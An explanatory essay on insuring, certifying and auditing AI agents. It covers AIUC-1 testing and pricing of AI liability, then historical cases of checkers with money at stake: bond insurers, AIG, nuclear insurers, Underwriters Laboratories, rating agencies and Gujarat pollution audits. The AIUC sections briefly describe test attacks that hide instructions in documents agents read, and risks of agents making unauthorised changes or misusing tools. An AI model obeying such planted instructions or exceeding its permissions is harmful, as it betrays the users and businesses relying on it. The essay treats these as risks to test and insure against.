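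A performance guarantee would not help in most of these cases. A vendor could in principle guarantee that an agent will make no unauthorised changes, but one such change might cost the customer nothing or ruin it, so the two would find it hard to agree on a payment in advance.

An exclusion can also take away the main advantage of a guarantee. Suppose the fraud detector's insurer excludes faults in an underlying model from another company. The insurer can no longer settle a claim just by counting misses, because it has to find out what caused them. Trout and colleagues explain that an investigator might rerun the same prompts on the underlying model alone, check the data the vendor used to adapt it, and review the vendor's instructions to it. They say an insurer without detailed logs often could not tell whether the vendor or the model's developer was at fault.

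### AIUC's standard, audit and insurance

AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, combines liability insurance with a technical standard and an audit. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Co-founder Rune Kvist was an early Anthropic employee. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would set standards for AI agents, have auditors try to make the agents fail, and offer insurance priced according to how safe each system is.

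The standard, AIUC-1, covers six areas:

- Data and privacy, such as leaks of customer data.
- Security, including attempts to trick an agent into ignoring its instructions.
- Safety, meaning harmful outputs.
- Reliability, including hallucinations and unauthorised use of software tools.
- Accountability, such as who approves an agent and what happens when it fails.
- Society, which includes misuse for cyberattacks and threats to national security.

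A company must meet both technical and organisational requirements. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare, gives a total of 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. For hallucinations, AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether a source supports an answer, and citations that users can follow. Trout and colleagues contrast this with ISO 42001, an older international standard for managing AI, which does not mention hallucinations. AIUC-1 also requires an agent to reach certain test scores, whereas ISO 42001 requires testing but sets no benchmarks.

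AIUC-1 applies to the product a company builds or uses, and has no controls for the developers of the underlying models. An agent's maker can add filters and restrict which tools the agent can use, but it usually cannot fix a fault in another developer's model.

#### Who tests and who audits

AIUC and an outside auditor divide the work of certification. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, announced in February that AIUC would run the technical tests and issue the certificates, while Schellman would collect audit evidence and write detailed reports. Other firms have since taken up auditing. BSI offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must review the code, settings and logs of the system in use.

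Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), the company first chooses which agents to certify, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps fix them. Underwriters Laboratories refused to give manufacturers this kind of help. Next, AIUC tests the agent against realistic attacks, and the auditor then decides whether the company meets the standard.

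ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. The tests imitate documented failures of real AI systems. For example, one test might try to make a customer service agent invent a refund policy, and another might hide instructions in a document the agent has to read.

A certificate lasts 12 months. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the AI company Fin, says the agent must go through technical tests at least every three months to keep its certificate. The auditor reviews the operational controls once a year. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so a company that passed in January may face different requirements in April.

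#### Who carries the risk

AIUC designs the tests, but other companies provide the insurance. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) says AIUC works with some of the largest insurers to insure companies that meet its standard. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that the policies cover up to $50 million in losses. The certificate that the software company Lovable earned in August 2026 came with underwriting from Lloyd's (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*).

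These policies pay when an agent causes harm, such as exposing customers' personal data or giving wrong tax information. If a certified agent does worse on its next quarterly test, its owner may lose the certificate, but the score doesn't trigger a payment. A performance guarantee, by contrast, pays when the agent scores badly enough in real use.

### Pricing without a claims record

An insurer can often price a guarantee from the vendor's own history. Suppose that, out of 100 months, the fraud detector missed 2% or less in 88, 2.6% in ten, and 4% in two. The insurer can then calculate how much it would expect to pay out each year under different promises.

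| Promised maximum miss rate | Payment in a 2.6% month | Payment in a 4% month | Expected payments per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $90,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| 2.5% | $15,000 | $225,000 | $72,000 |
| 3% | $0 | $150,000 | $36,000 |

The vendor would like to promise 2% because a strict promise attracts customers, but the premium would be several times the premium for a 3% promise. The high premium is therefore a warning to an overconfident vendor, if the insurer's estimates are right. The rare 4% months contribute $72,000 of the $180,000, and two years of data might not include one.

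It is harder to price liability for an agent that does many kinds of work, because there are few past claims to go by. In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues propose a formula that uses test results to fill the gap:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident each time someone uses the system, and exposure is how much they use it. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for correlated losses, which affect many policies together because they share a cause. The following invented figures are for an agent that answers questions from a bank's customers.

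| Factor | Where the insurer gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Costs of similar incidents, and attempts to break the system | $2,000 per incident |
| Probability | Tests under normal working conditions | 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| Exposure | Records of how much the bank uses the agent | 1 million conversations a year |
| System specification | Safeguards, human oversight and the agent's freedom to act | 0.9 |
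| Sector | Greater legal risk in finance | 1.2 |
| Accumulation loading | Estimate of correlated losses | 1.1 |
| Profit margin | The insurer's choice | 10% |

The first three figures imply 100 incidents a year, costing $200,000 in total. The next three raise the cost to $237,600, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $264,000. If better safeguards cut the measured failure rate to one in 20,000 conversations, the premium would fall to $132,000, which would give the bank a reason to pay for the safeguards.

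The insurer can estimate severity partly from human mistakes. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. The insurer can also hire testers to attack the system and see how much damage they can do, which helps set an upper limit on severity. For exposure, the report recommends measuring actual use, because a large company might use an agent only to summarise a few internal documents.

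Test scores have two advantages over past claims: they describe the customer's own system, and they describe its current version. The first matters because two products built on the same model can fail at very different rates. Trout and colleagues also want bigger rewards for good results, and cite nuclear insurers, whose premiums can differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports.

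But the probability in the formula is only as accurate as the test used to estimate it. If the agent actually caused an incident in one conversation out of 5,000, claims would exceed $400,000 a year, while the premium would be only $264,000. The kind of test matters too. Trout and colleagues use attacks to estimate how bad a failure could be, and tests under normal conditions to estimate how often failures happen. AIUC-1's thousands of simulated attacks seem better suited to estimating how bad a failure could be, since most of a bank's customers are not trying to trick its chatbot.

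The formula is only a sketch. It has no separate term for the insurer's running costs, so the profit margin would have to cover salaries, commissions and any testing the insurer pays for. An insurer might be able to afford thorough tests on a $264,000 policy but not on a $2,000 one, so small customers will probably need cheap, automated tests.

### How much of this insurance exists?

The market was still small in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that standalone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Trout and colleagues say that the largest businesses will need limits 10 to 100 times higher, and that insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they work together.

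There seems to be no public estimate of the total market for AI guarantees. For comparison, Claims Journal cites Munich Re's estimate that the cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025. Trout and colleagues' estimate for policies that don't mention AI implies that policies written for AI, including guarantees, account for less than a tenth of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

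AIUC has added customers in new fields. ElevenLabs was the first company to have an active insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors and advisers, announced in May that it was the first in its field to earn the certificate. Lovable was the first coding-agent platform to earn it. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American accountants' institute joined AIUC in October to offer a certification that reviews the business risks of AI systems and agents. These announcements show that companies want certificates, but they don't show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

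Evidence about paid claims would be more useful. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that insurers already had claims experience with guarantees, but did not say how many claims they had paid or how much those claims cost. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Insurance moves* that one in five policyholders has filed an AI-related claim. Insurers may have rejected some of those claims, and an AI-related claim need not involve a guarantee. To judge how well insurers have checked AI systems, one would want to know how often insured systems missed their thresholds and how that compared with the insurers' forecasts.

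Trout and colleagues expect guarantees to make up a shrinking share of the insurance written for AI. This is plausible, because businesses increasingly want agents that can do many different tasks, and their performance is hard to reduce to one number. The share could shrink even if insurers sell more guarantees every year, since liability cover may grow faster. That growth would benefit AIUC, which offers liability cover.

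## Does having money at stake make a checker careful?

When an insurer backs an AI vendor's promise, the vendor's customer gets paid if the system fails. The insurer's backing also gives the customer a reason to expect the system to work, provided the insurer is careful with its own money. Before 2008, many bond investors wrongly assumed that the companies insuring mortgage securities were being careful.

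### The bond insurers and AIG

Ambac and MBIA started in the 1970s by insuring the bonds of American cities and states. If a borrower missed a payment, the insurer made it on the original due date. Cities rarely default, and the two companies aimed to insure only bonds on which they expected no losses.

They later took the same approach to structured securities, including CDOs built from mortgage securities. Their own analysts studied each deal and negotiated its terms instead of simply copying the ratings, and for CDOs they mostly insured the top layer. But they generally relied on lenders' promises about the quality of individual home loans. In 2008 MBIA sued the lender Countrywide, saying it had reviewed the files of loans in default and found that most of the loans broke Countrywide's own lending rules. Checking a sample of files before issuing the policies would have been a cheaper way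 for MBIA to learn this.

The bond insurers also depended on the rating agencies for their own AAA ratings, without which their guarantees were worth little. At the end of 2007, Ambac had guaranteed more than $500 billion of debt and had roughly $15 billion to pay claims, so losses of 3% on that debt would have used up the money. The agencies considered this enough because they expected very few defaults. If they were too optimistic about housing, the same mistake would make both the security and its insurer look safe.

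Ambac lost about $3 billion in 2007 and more than $5 billion in 2008, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. MBIA lost about $4.5 billion over the same two years. Both lost their AAA ratings in 2008, so the investors who held their guarantees could no longer be sure of getting paid.

AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, made similar promises through its unit AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. In these contracts, one party pays a regular fee and the other covers the loss if a security defaults. By the end of 2007, the unit had covered about $78 billion of the safest layers of CDOs, many of them backed by subprime mortgages. The fees were often only around 0.1% of the covered amount per year. At that price, AIG would lose money if a total loss happened more than once in a thousand years on average.

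AIG's own model estimated how likely the CDOs were to default. It did not cover the risk that AIG would have to hand over cash as security, which many of the contracts required if the CDOs fell in value or AIG's own rating fell. By the end of September 2008, AIG had written down the contracts by about $33 billion. It could not meet the demands for cash, which came on top of heavy losses in another part of its business, and the Federal Reserve had to lend it up to $85 billion.

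The government rescued AIG, but Ambac's shareholders lost nearly everything, so at least some of these companies had a real stake. A stake gives an insurer a reason to look for bad news, but not the information needed to find it. The bond insurers' forecasts relied on much the same housing history as the rating agencies' models.

Having money at stake did have some effect. AIG Financial Products decided in early 2006 to stop covering new deals backed by subprime loans, after some of its staff realised how much subprime debt the deals contained. But it kept the contracts it had already signed. Another bond insurer, Assured Guaranty, mostly avoided CDOs built from mortgage securities and survived the crash. All these companies had money at stake, so that alone cannot explain why some were more careful.

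### Did nuclear insurers know better than the government?

Nuclear power is a much better example for supporters of insurers. Trout writes that insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor years (a reactor year is one reactor operating for one year), while the estimate in the latest government report was one in 20,000. According to Trout, the insurers turned out to be roughly right, and their pricing was remarkably accurate "at least as early as the 1970s".

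Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) calculated the one-in-400 estimate from insurance premiums in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. The insurers did not publish it themselves. For example, an average plant paid $380,000 in 1981 for liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. Chernick and colleagues assumed that 30% of this went on expenses and that nearly all the rest was for major accidents, which would cost the pool $73 million to $93 million each. The pool would then break even if a reactor had such an accident once every 280 to 350 years. After allowing for investment income and refunds, and making similar calculations for property cover, they settled on about one in 400, with extremes of one in 200 and one in 750.

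These premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. By early 1981, according to the same report, America's commercial light-water reactors had run for 517 reactor years with one accident bad enough to close a reactor for good. The larger reactors had run for 416. An insurer could have reached the famous estimate by dividing one accident by the years of operation, so the estimate isn't evidence that insurers saw the danger before the accident.

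The government figure came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published four years before the accident. The figure was also for a slightly different event, the melting of a reactor's core. Insurers have to pay for some accidents that release little radiation, and Chernick and colleagues warn that the two sets of results are "not strictly comparable".

Premiums from before the accident are a fairer test. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes a calculation that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers were charging $1,000 for each additional $1 million of cover above $40 million. Denenberg subtracted 42% for expenses, which left $580 to pay for a possible $1 million loss and implied odds of about one in 1,700 a year.

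Smaller accidents are more likely, and insurers charged more for the first few million dollars of cover. For an accident as costly to outsiders as Three Mile Island, which led to a $25 million settlement, Wood puts the odds implied by the insurers' prices at about one in 1,060 per reactor-year, while the government study implied one in 33,000. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years. The chance of such an accident by then was 1.5% if the government study was right, and about 38% if the insurers' odds were right.

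So the insurers' prices, even those set before the accident, look more accurate than the government's study, though they were too low. But one accident cannot show how accurate either estimate was. The prices may not have been estimates at all, since the manager of the insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. If that was the minimum charge, insurers would have charged it even for a much safer reactor. They also refused to sell more than $95 million of cover, so we cannot tell from their prices how they judged the risk of larger disasters.

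Trout also cites an official memorandum as showing that the insurers had been more accurate. In that memorandum, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, Taylor (1992) finds that accidents became less likely after the 1970s, but doesn't assess insurers' estimates and warns of "large uncertainties" in the absolute figures. The NRC has since cautioned against predicting accidents from past totals, because reactors differ and their owners have made them safer over time.

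There is better evidence that nuclear insurers can tell which plants are safer. Trout reports that the safety ratings American Nuclear Insurers gives individual plants partly agree with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. This suggests that the insurer's engineers notice real differences, though they may have learned of some from the regulator.

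The nuclear insurers had much less at stake than Ambac. A total loss at one plant in 1980 would have cost the pool $460 million, and foreign reinsurers would have paid half. Chernick and colleagues calculate that the remaining $230 million was about 4% of a year's profits for a group of large American insurers. Several insurers' annual reports for 1979 barely mentioned Three Mile Island, and often discussed hurricanes in more detail. Ambac had its whole future at stake and still misjudged the danger, so a larger stake does not reliably make a checker more accurate. The nuclear insurers did assume that a disaster could happen, and they limited what they would owe if it did.

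### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's article on regulation by insurance tries to explain why insurers succeed in some fields and fail in others. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer prevents more harm than the moral hazard from the cover adds. Suppose a company causes $10 million of harm in an average year when uninsured, and $13 million once insured because it takes more risks. If the insurer's inspections prevent $5 million of this, the total falls to $8 million, which is less than before the company was insured. If they prevent only $1 million, the total is $12 million, and the insurance has increased the harm.

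Trout first asks how badly the company's incentives were distorted before it bought insurance. A company with $1 billion in assets has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $20 billion, because it would be bankrupt either way. Competitors may also be pushing it to launch products early, or its founders may be too confident. An insurer has less to correct when a product harms its own buyers, because they will avoid a product with a bad reputation. Whether the insurer corrects anything depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market.

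Insurers put more effort into large business customers than into households. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Individuals can still respond to monitoring. In one American study, drivers who chose to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitoring started.

The kind of risk matters partly because of how insurers enter a new market. They usually start with small policies that have many exclusions and learn about the danger from claims, which saves them the cost of studying it beforehand. They cannot afford to learn about catastrophes this way. Studies of pollution insurance seem to fit this pattern. Trout cites evidence that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes companies more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage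 tanks reduces harm.

But insurers do badly with catastrophes they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout argues that insurers price a danger fairly well once they know they are covering it, even with little data, and that governments didn't foresee these attacks either. The bond insurers are a difficult case for this argument, because they knew they were covering mortgage securities. Saying that they overlooked a national fall in house prices is a weak defence, because an insurer can overlook some part of almost any danger.

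Trout says scholars agree that mutuals, which their customers own, prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors. Members pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other. Specialist insurers also do well because they get to know an industry. But specialisation cannot be enough, since Ambac and MBIA did little except guarantee bonds and still misjudged the risks.

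Trout generally prefers a market with few insurers, because competition reduces what each insurer gains from prevention. The exception is when courts apply a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was less careful than it should have been. Courts often judge this by comparing the company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep its claims low by making sure every customer meets the usual standard. It may lose money if research raises that standard. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

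### A mutual owned by AI developers

By these criteria, a catastrophe caused by a leading AI developer is the sort of risk that insurers could help with most, but they don't want to cover it. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover such a risk up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

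Trout's solution is to require the few most advanced developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specific catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that insures only the company that owns it. Google and Microsoft already use captives for some risks, but a captive is not independent of the company it would be checking. The developers could instead form a mutual and insure each other. If they refused, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

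The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that American power companies formed after Three Mile Island. It insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants, and uses the inspections to help set premiums. The institute can be tough on its members. It once passed damaging information to the regulator, and two senior executives at a company that owned a nuclear plant lost their jobs as a result.

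Trout gives another example from nuclear history that helps show what kind of stake works. From 1975, American law made all nuclear operators share the cost of any accident too large for ordinary insurance, so each had money at stake in the others' safety. But they would pay only after an accident, and they did not set up a serious system for checking each other until one happened. Trout thinks it helped that they then began paying premiums in advance. The shock of the accident and the threat of stricter regulation must have helped too, so it's hard to say how much difference the premiums made.

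An AI mutual could use its members' engineers, who understand the technology much better than insurers do. But if five developers each paid $40 million a year, the mutual would need ten years to collect $2 billion, even without claims or expenses. Until then it would have to buy reinsurance or be able to demand more money from its members, perhaps just after an accident had hurt them all. The members are also fierce competitors with secrets to protect.

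Members might not want strict rules either. Trout points out that no single member would control the board. But the members might all agree to be lenient about a practice they all found profitable, and a mutual of five companies has few outsiders to object. The nuclear institute worked alongside a regulator that could take away a plant's licence, and Trout accepts that this threat was important.

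### What a real stake requires

The history suggests three conditions for a stake that gives a checker good reason to be careful:

- The checker keeps a meaningful share of the loss.
- It has enough capital to pay that share.
- The people who make its decisions are still affected when the loss arrives.

Ambac met the first condition but not the second. An insurer that promises more than it can pay is in the same position as the company with $1 billion in assets, because losses beyond what it can pay fall on someone else. Both conditions are hard to meet for a catastrophe, since a larger promise gives the insurer more reason to be careful but also makes it more likely to run out of money.

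The third condition matters because the company's interests may differ from those of its staff. An underwriter who gets a bonus for this year's sales may not mind a claim that will arrive in ten years. Trout cites the suggestion that underwriters sometimes charge too little for slow-developing risks, such as illness from asbestos, and leave the consequences to their successors. AIG also counted its fees for covering CDOs as income for years before any losses appeared.

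An insurer that meets all three conditions can be careful and still be wrong. But if it fails to meet one of them, its willingness to insure a product gives the buyer weaker evidence that the product is safe.

### Who would lose money on an AI policy?

A managing general agent does an insurer's underwriting but may bear none of the risk. Suppose an agent sells 200 AI liability policies for $200,000 each and keeps a 20% commission. It earns $8 million from $40 million of premiums. If it relaxes its standards and sells 20% more policies, it earns another $1.6 million, while the insurers that supply the capital pay the extra claims.

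Suppose one of those customers has an accident that causes $40 million of harm. The customer's policy has a $10 million limit, and the insurer has passed 60% of the risk to a reinsurer.

| Party | Share of the $40 million |
|---|---|
| Managing general agent | $0 |
| Insurer | $4 million |
| Reinsurer | $6 million |
| Customer, or the victims if it cannot pay | $30 million |

The agent examines the customer but pays none of the claims. The reinsurer pays more than the agent or the insurer, although it may never have spoken to the customer. The agent still has something to lose, because an insurer that suffers enough bad claims will stop letting it issue policies. This risk is closer to a rating agency's concern for its reputation than to the stake of an insurer that pays its own claims. It gives the agent good reason to be careful if losses arrive quickly, but the agent's founders may have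 sold the business before a slower loss appears.

Insurers can improve the agent's incentives by paying part of its commission only if the policies are profitable. But the agent then loses the same bonus whether the year's losses are $50 million or $500 million. It would have more reason to worry about very large losses if it had to keep a share of the risk on every policy, or return some of its commission when claims were high.

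Armilla underwrites for other companies in this way, but its product page does not give its commission or state whether it keeps any of the risk. AIUC also leaves the insurance to other companies. A buyer deciding how much weight to give either company's approval should ask about its commission and whether it keeps any risk. Knowing how much risk the insurers behind them pass on to reinsurers would be just as useful, but there seem to be no public figures.

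Passing risk on does not always weaken the checking. Munich Re, for example, is a reinsurer, but it also supplies technical expertise for Mosaic's guarantees. If the company that studies the evidence also takes much of the loss, it matters less which company issued the policy. The danger is greatest when every company in the chain assumes that another has checked the risk closely. Each buyer of a CDO could assume this of the bank, the rating agency and the bond insurer.

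The insurers backing today's AI policies can probably pay what they have promised. Armilla's backers are rated "Excellent" or "Superior" by AM Best, an agency that grades insurers' financial strength. Ambac's AAA rating shows that such grades aren't completely reliable, but AI policies have limits of about $2 million to $50 million, which is small for a large insurer unless many customers claim at once.

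Those limits are also small compared with the harm a serious failure could cause. Trout puts the harm at about $10 billion for the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 and tens of billions for the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of a $10 billion AI accident, from one in 100 to one in 200. It would save society an average of $50 million a year. An insurer with a $50 million limit would save only $250,000, so it wouldn't pay for a safeguard that cost $1 million. With a $2 billion limit, it would save $10 million and so would pay for the safeguard.

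Trout replies that the limit need not match the worst possible harm, because insurers and their customers probably don't become much more careful once the potential loss is large enough. That is plausible for a loss that would ruin the company, but $50 million would not ruin a large insurer. Low limits also make it cheap to sell policies first and learn from the claims later. Start-ups such as AIUC want insurers to test AI systems before covering them, but at these limits a backer could reasonably decide that extensive testing isn't worth the expense.

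How soon losses appear depends on the policy. Many liability policies now cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Older policies often covered any harm that happened during their term, even if nobody sued for decades, which is how asbestos claims reached insurers so late. The newer policies give underwriters quicker feedback, but they also let an insurer avoid paying for a slow-developing harm by declining to renew before the lawsuits begin.

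## Does it matter who pays the checker and who chooses it?

Fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, but since 1917 it has been funded by fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests. Credit rating agencies were also paid by the companies they examined, and they gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed. The laboratory's label has kept its value, so such fees don't always make a checker unreliable. Other details of the arrangement probably matter, including who chooses the checker and whether its fee depends on the verdict.

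### From insurers' money to a stock listing

Both sides had reasons to want the 1917 split. C.F. Shallcross of the National Board, the insurers' association that had supported the laboratory, wrote to Merrill that the board needed to stay out of lawsuits over products such as wire, hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill wanted the laboratory to be independent because some outsiders thought it served the insurers' agenda. Funding from those who bear the losses can also arouse suspicion, since a manufacturer whose hose fails a test may think the insurers wanted it to fail.

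Manufacturers owed the fee whether or not a product passed, so the fee gave the laboratory no reason to be lenient. But products that passed went on to factory inspections and labels, which meant more work for the laboratory and gave it some reason to pass them. According to Underwriters Laboratories, its output of labels grew from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923. The pass rate of about half seems to date from around 1916, so it suggests that the laboratory was strict before the split but doesn't show whether it stayed strict afterwards.

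Insurers kept some influence even after they stopped paying for the laboratory. A manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired its board from 1921 to 1938, and underwriters sat on the councils that approved its reports. Insurers also used the laboratory's label when they judged a risk, so the label that manufacturers paid for was valuable largely because insurers trusted it.

The laboratory remained a nonprofit for most of its history. In 2012 it moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which a nonprofit continued to own. In April 2024 UL Solutions (2024) announced that the nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, would sell 33.8 million shares to the public at $28 each. The nonprofit ultimately sold 38.87 million shares for nearly $1.1 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), the company's law firm. It received all the proceeds.

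Bloomberg's *UL backer to sell 20 million shares after stock nearly doubles* (2024) reported that the share price had almost doubled by September, valuing the company at $10.8 billion, and that the nonprofit was selling another 20 million shares. These figures imply it would still own roughly 70% of the company after the sale. A nonprofit majority owner may care more about safety than other shareholders do, but it also gets money for its own work when the share price rises.

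There seems to be no study of whether UL Solutions has become more lenient since the listing. The nearest comparison is Moody's, whose employees testified that the company put more emphasis on revenue and market share after it went public in 2000.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which two of Moody's shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, had important stakes. Together, the two investors owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. The difference in ratings was greater when their stakes in the companies were larger and they had held them for longer. A ban on issuers' fees would not remove this kind of bias, because it comes from the agency's owners.

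### The circuit breakers that cheated

Federal Pacific Electric made household circuit breakers, which are supposed to cut off the current when too many appliances share a circuit. To earn the laboratory's label, a breaker had to carry its rated current without tripping, and trip within a set time when the current was too high.

Reliance Electric bought Federal Pacific in 1979 and told the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) the following year that many of the breakers did not fully meet the laboratory's requirements. Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018) quotes a 1982 filing in which Reliance said that Federal Pacific had obtained the label "through the use of deceptive and improper practices". ASHI's *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005) reports that a New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific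 had broken the state's consumer fraud law by cheating in the tests. According to the court's notice, reprinted in InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*, homeowners might receive up to three times the cost of replacing their breakers.

It is less clear how dangerous the breakers were. The CPSC's tests confirmed that the breakers failed some of the laboratory's requirements, but Reliance argued that they would still trip under most overloads, and that the remaining overloads were too small to overheat the wiring. The CPSC (1983) closed its investigation without deciding who was right. It estimated that the necessary research would cost several million dollars, and its budget that year was $34 million. Many households would have benefited from the research, but no single household had enough at stake to pay for it.

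The label failed seriously in this case, but the case is weak evidence against having manufacturers pay for testing. Federal Pacific deceived the laboratory, and a company willing to cheat could also have deceived a laboratory paid by insurers. It is worrying, though, that the regulator heard about the problem from the company's new owner and not from the laboratory's factory inspectors.

### When Standard & Poor's started charging issuers

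Moody's began to charge bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and the two agencies often rated the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this overlap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

A study of bond ratings found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A healthier economy would not easily explain S&P's rise, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

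S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This cut the interest on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only among bonds likely to bring S&P higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. It is therefore unlikely that S&P had simply decided its old standards were too harsh.

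Still, the study doesn't measure which ratings were more accurate, so S&P may have been somewhat too strict when investors paid. The difference of a fifth of a category is also tiny compared with the errors in mortgage ratings before 2008. The comparison shows that who pays can shift a checker's verdicts, but something else must have made the shift so much larger in the mortgage market, probably the arrangers' bargaining power and the difficulty of judging the securities.

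Despite this evidence, the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer payment, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This supports the agencies, but ratings can rank bonds correctly and still be much too high. If every exam grade goes up by twenty marks, the best student still comes top, but many who should have failed will pass.

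Payment by investors can also create conflicts of interest. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade corporate bonds that offered higher interest. Fazeli suggests that its customers wanted higher ratings on those bonds so they could buy them without setting aside the extra capital that regulators require for riskier ones.

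### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on how to pay a checker comes from Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution. In 1996 its High Court required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably inventing the numbers, despite rules that looked strict. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

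Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 that other factories reported paying.
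- Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those factories, 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were only just below it, perhaps because a much lower reading would have looked suspicious. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report pollution below the limit.

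The factories responded by polluting less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall in emissions, mostly at the dirtiest factories. That makes sense, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Honest audits would probably have had less effect if nobody had been ready to act on them.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' work under each system and found more accurate reports under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when it was in their financial interest.

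Higher pay alone probably does not explain the change. The researchers estimate that proper measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price. An auditor who took the larger fee and kept inventing numbers would have earned more, at least until the visiting engineers caught it.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new system got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. A reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business if factories could choose their auditors, even with some repeat measurements. If nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could quietly pay its assigned auditor for a better report. Some non-randomised evidence suggests that the second-year bonus helped further.

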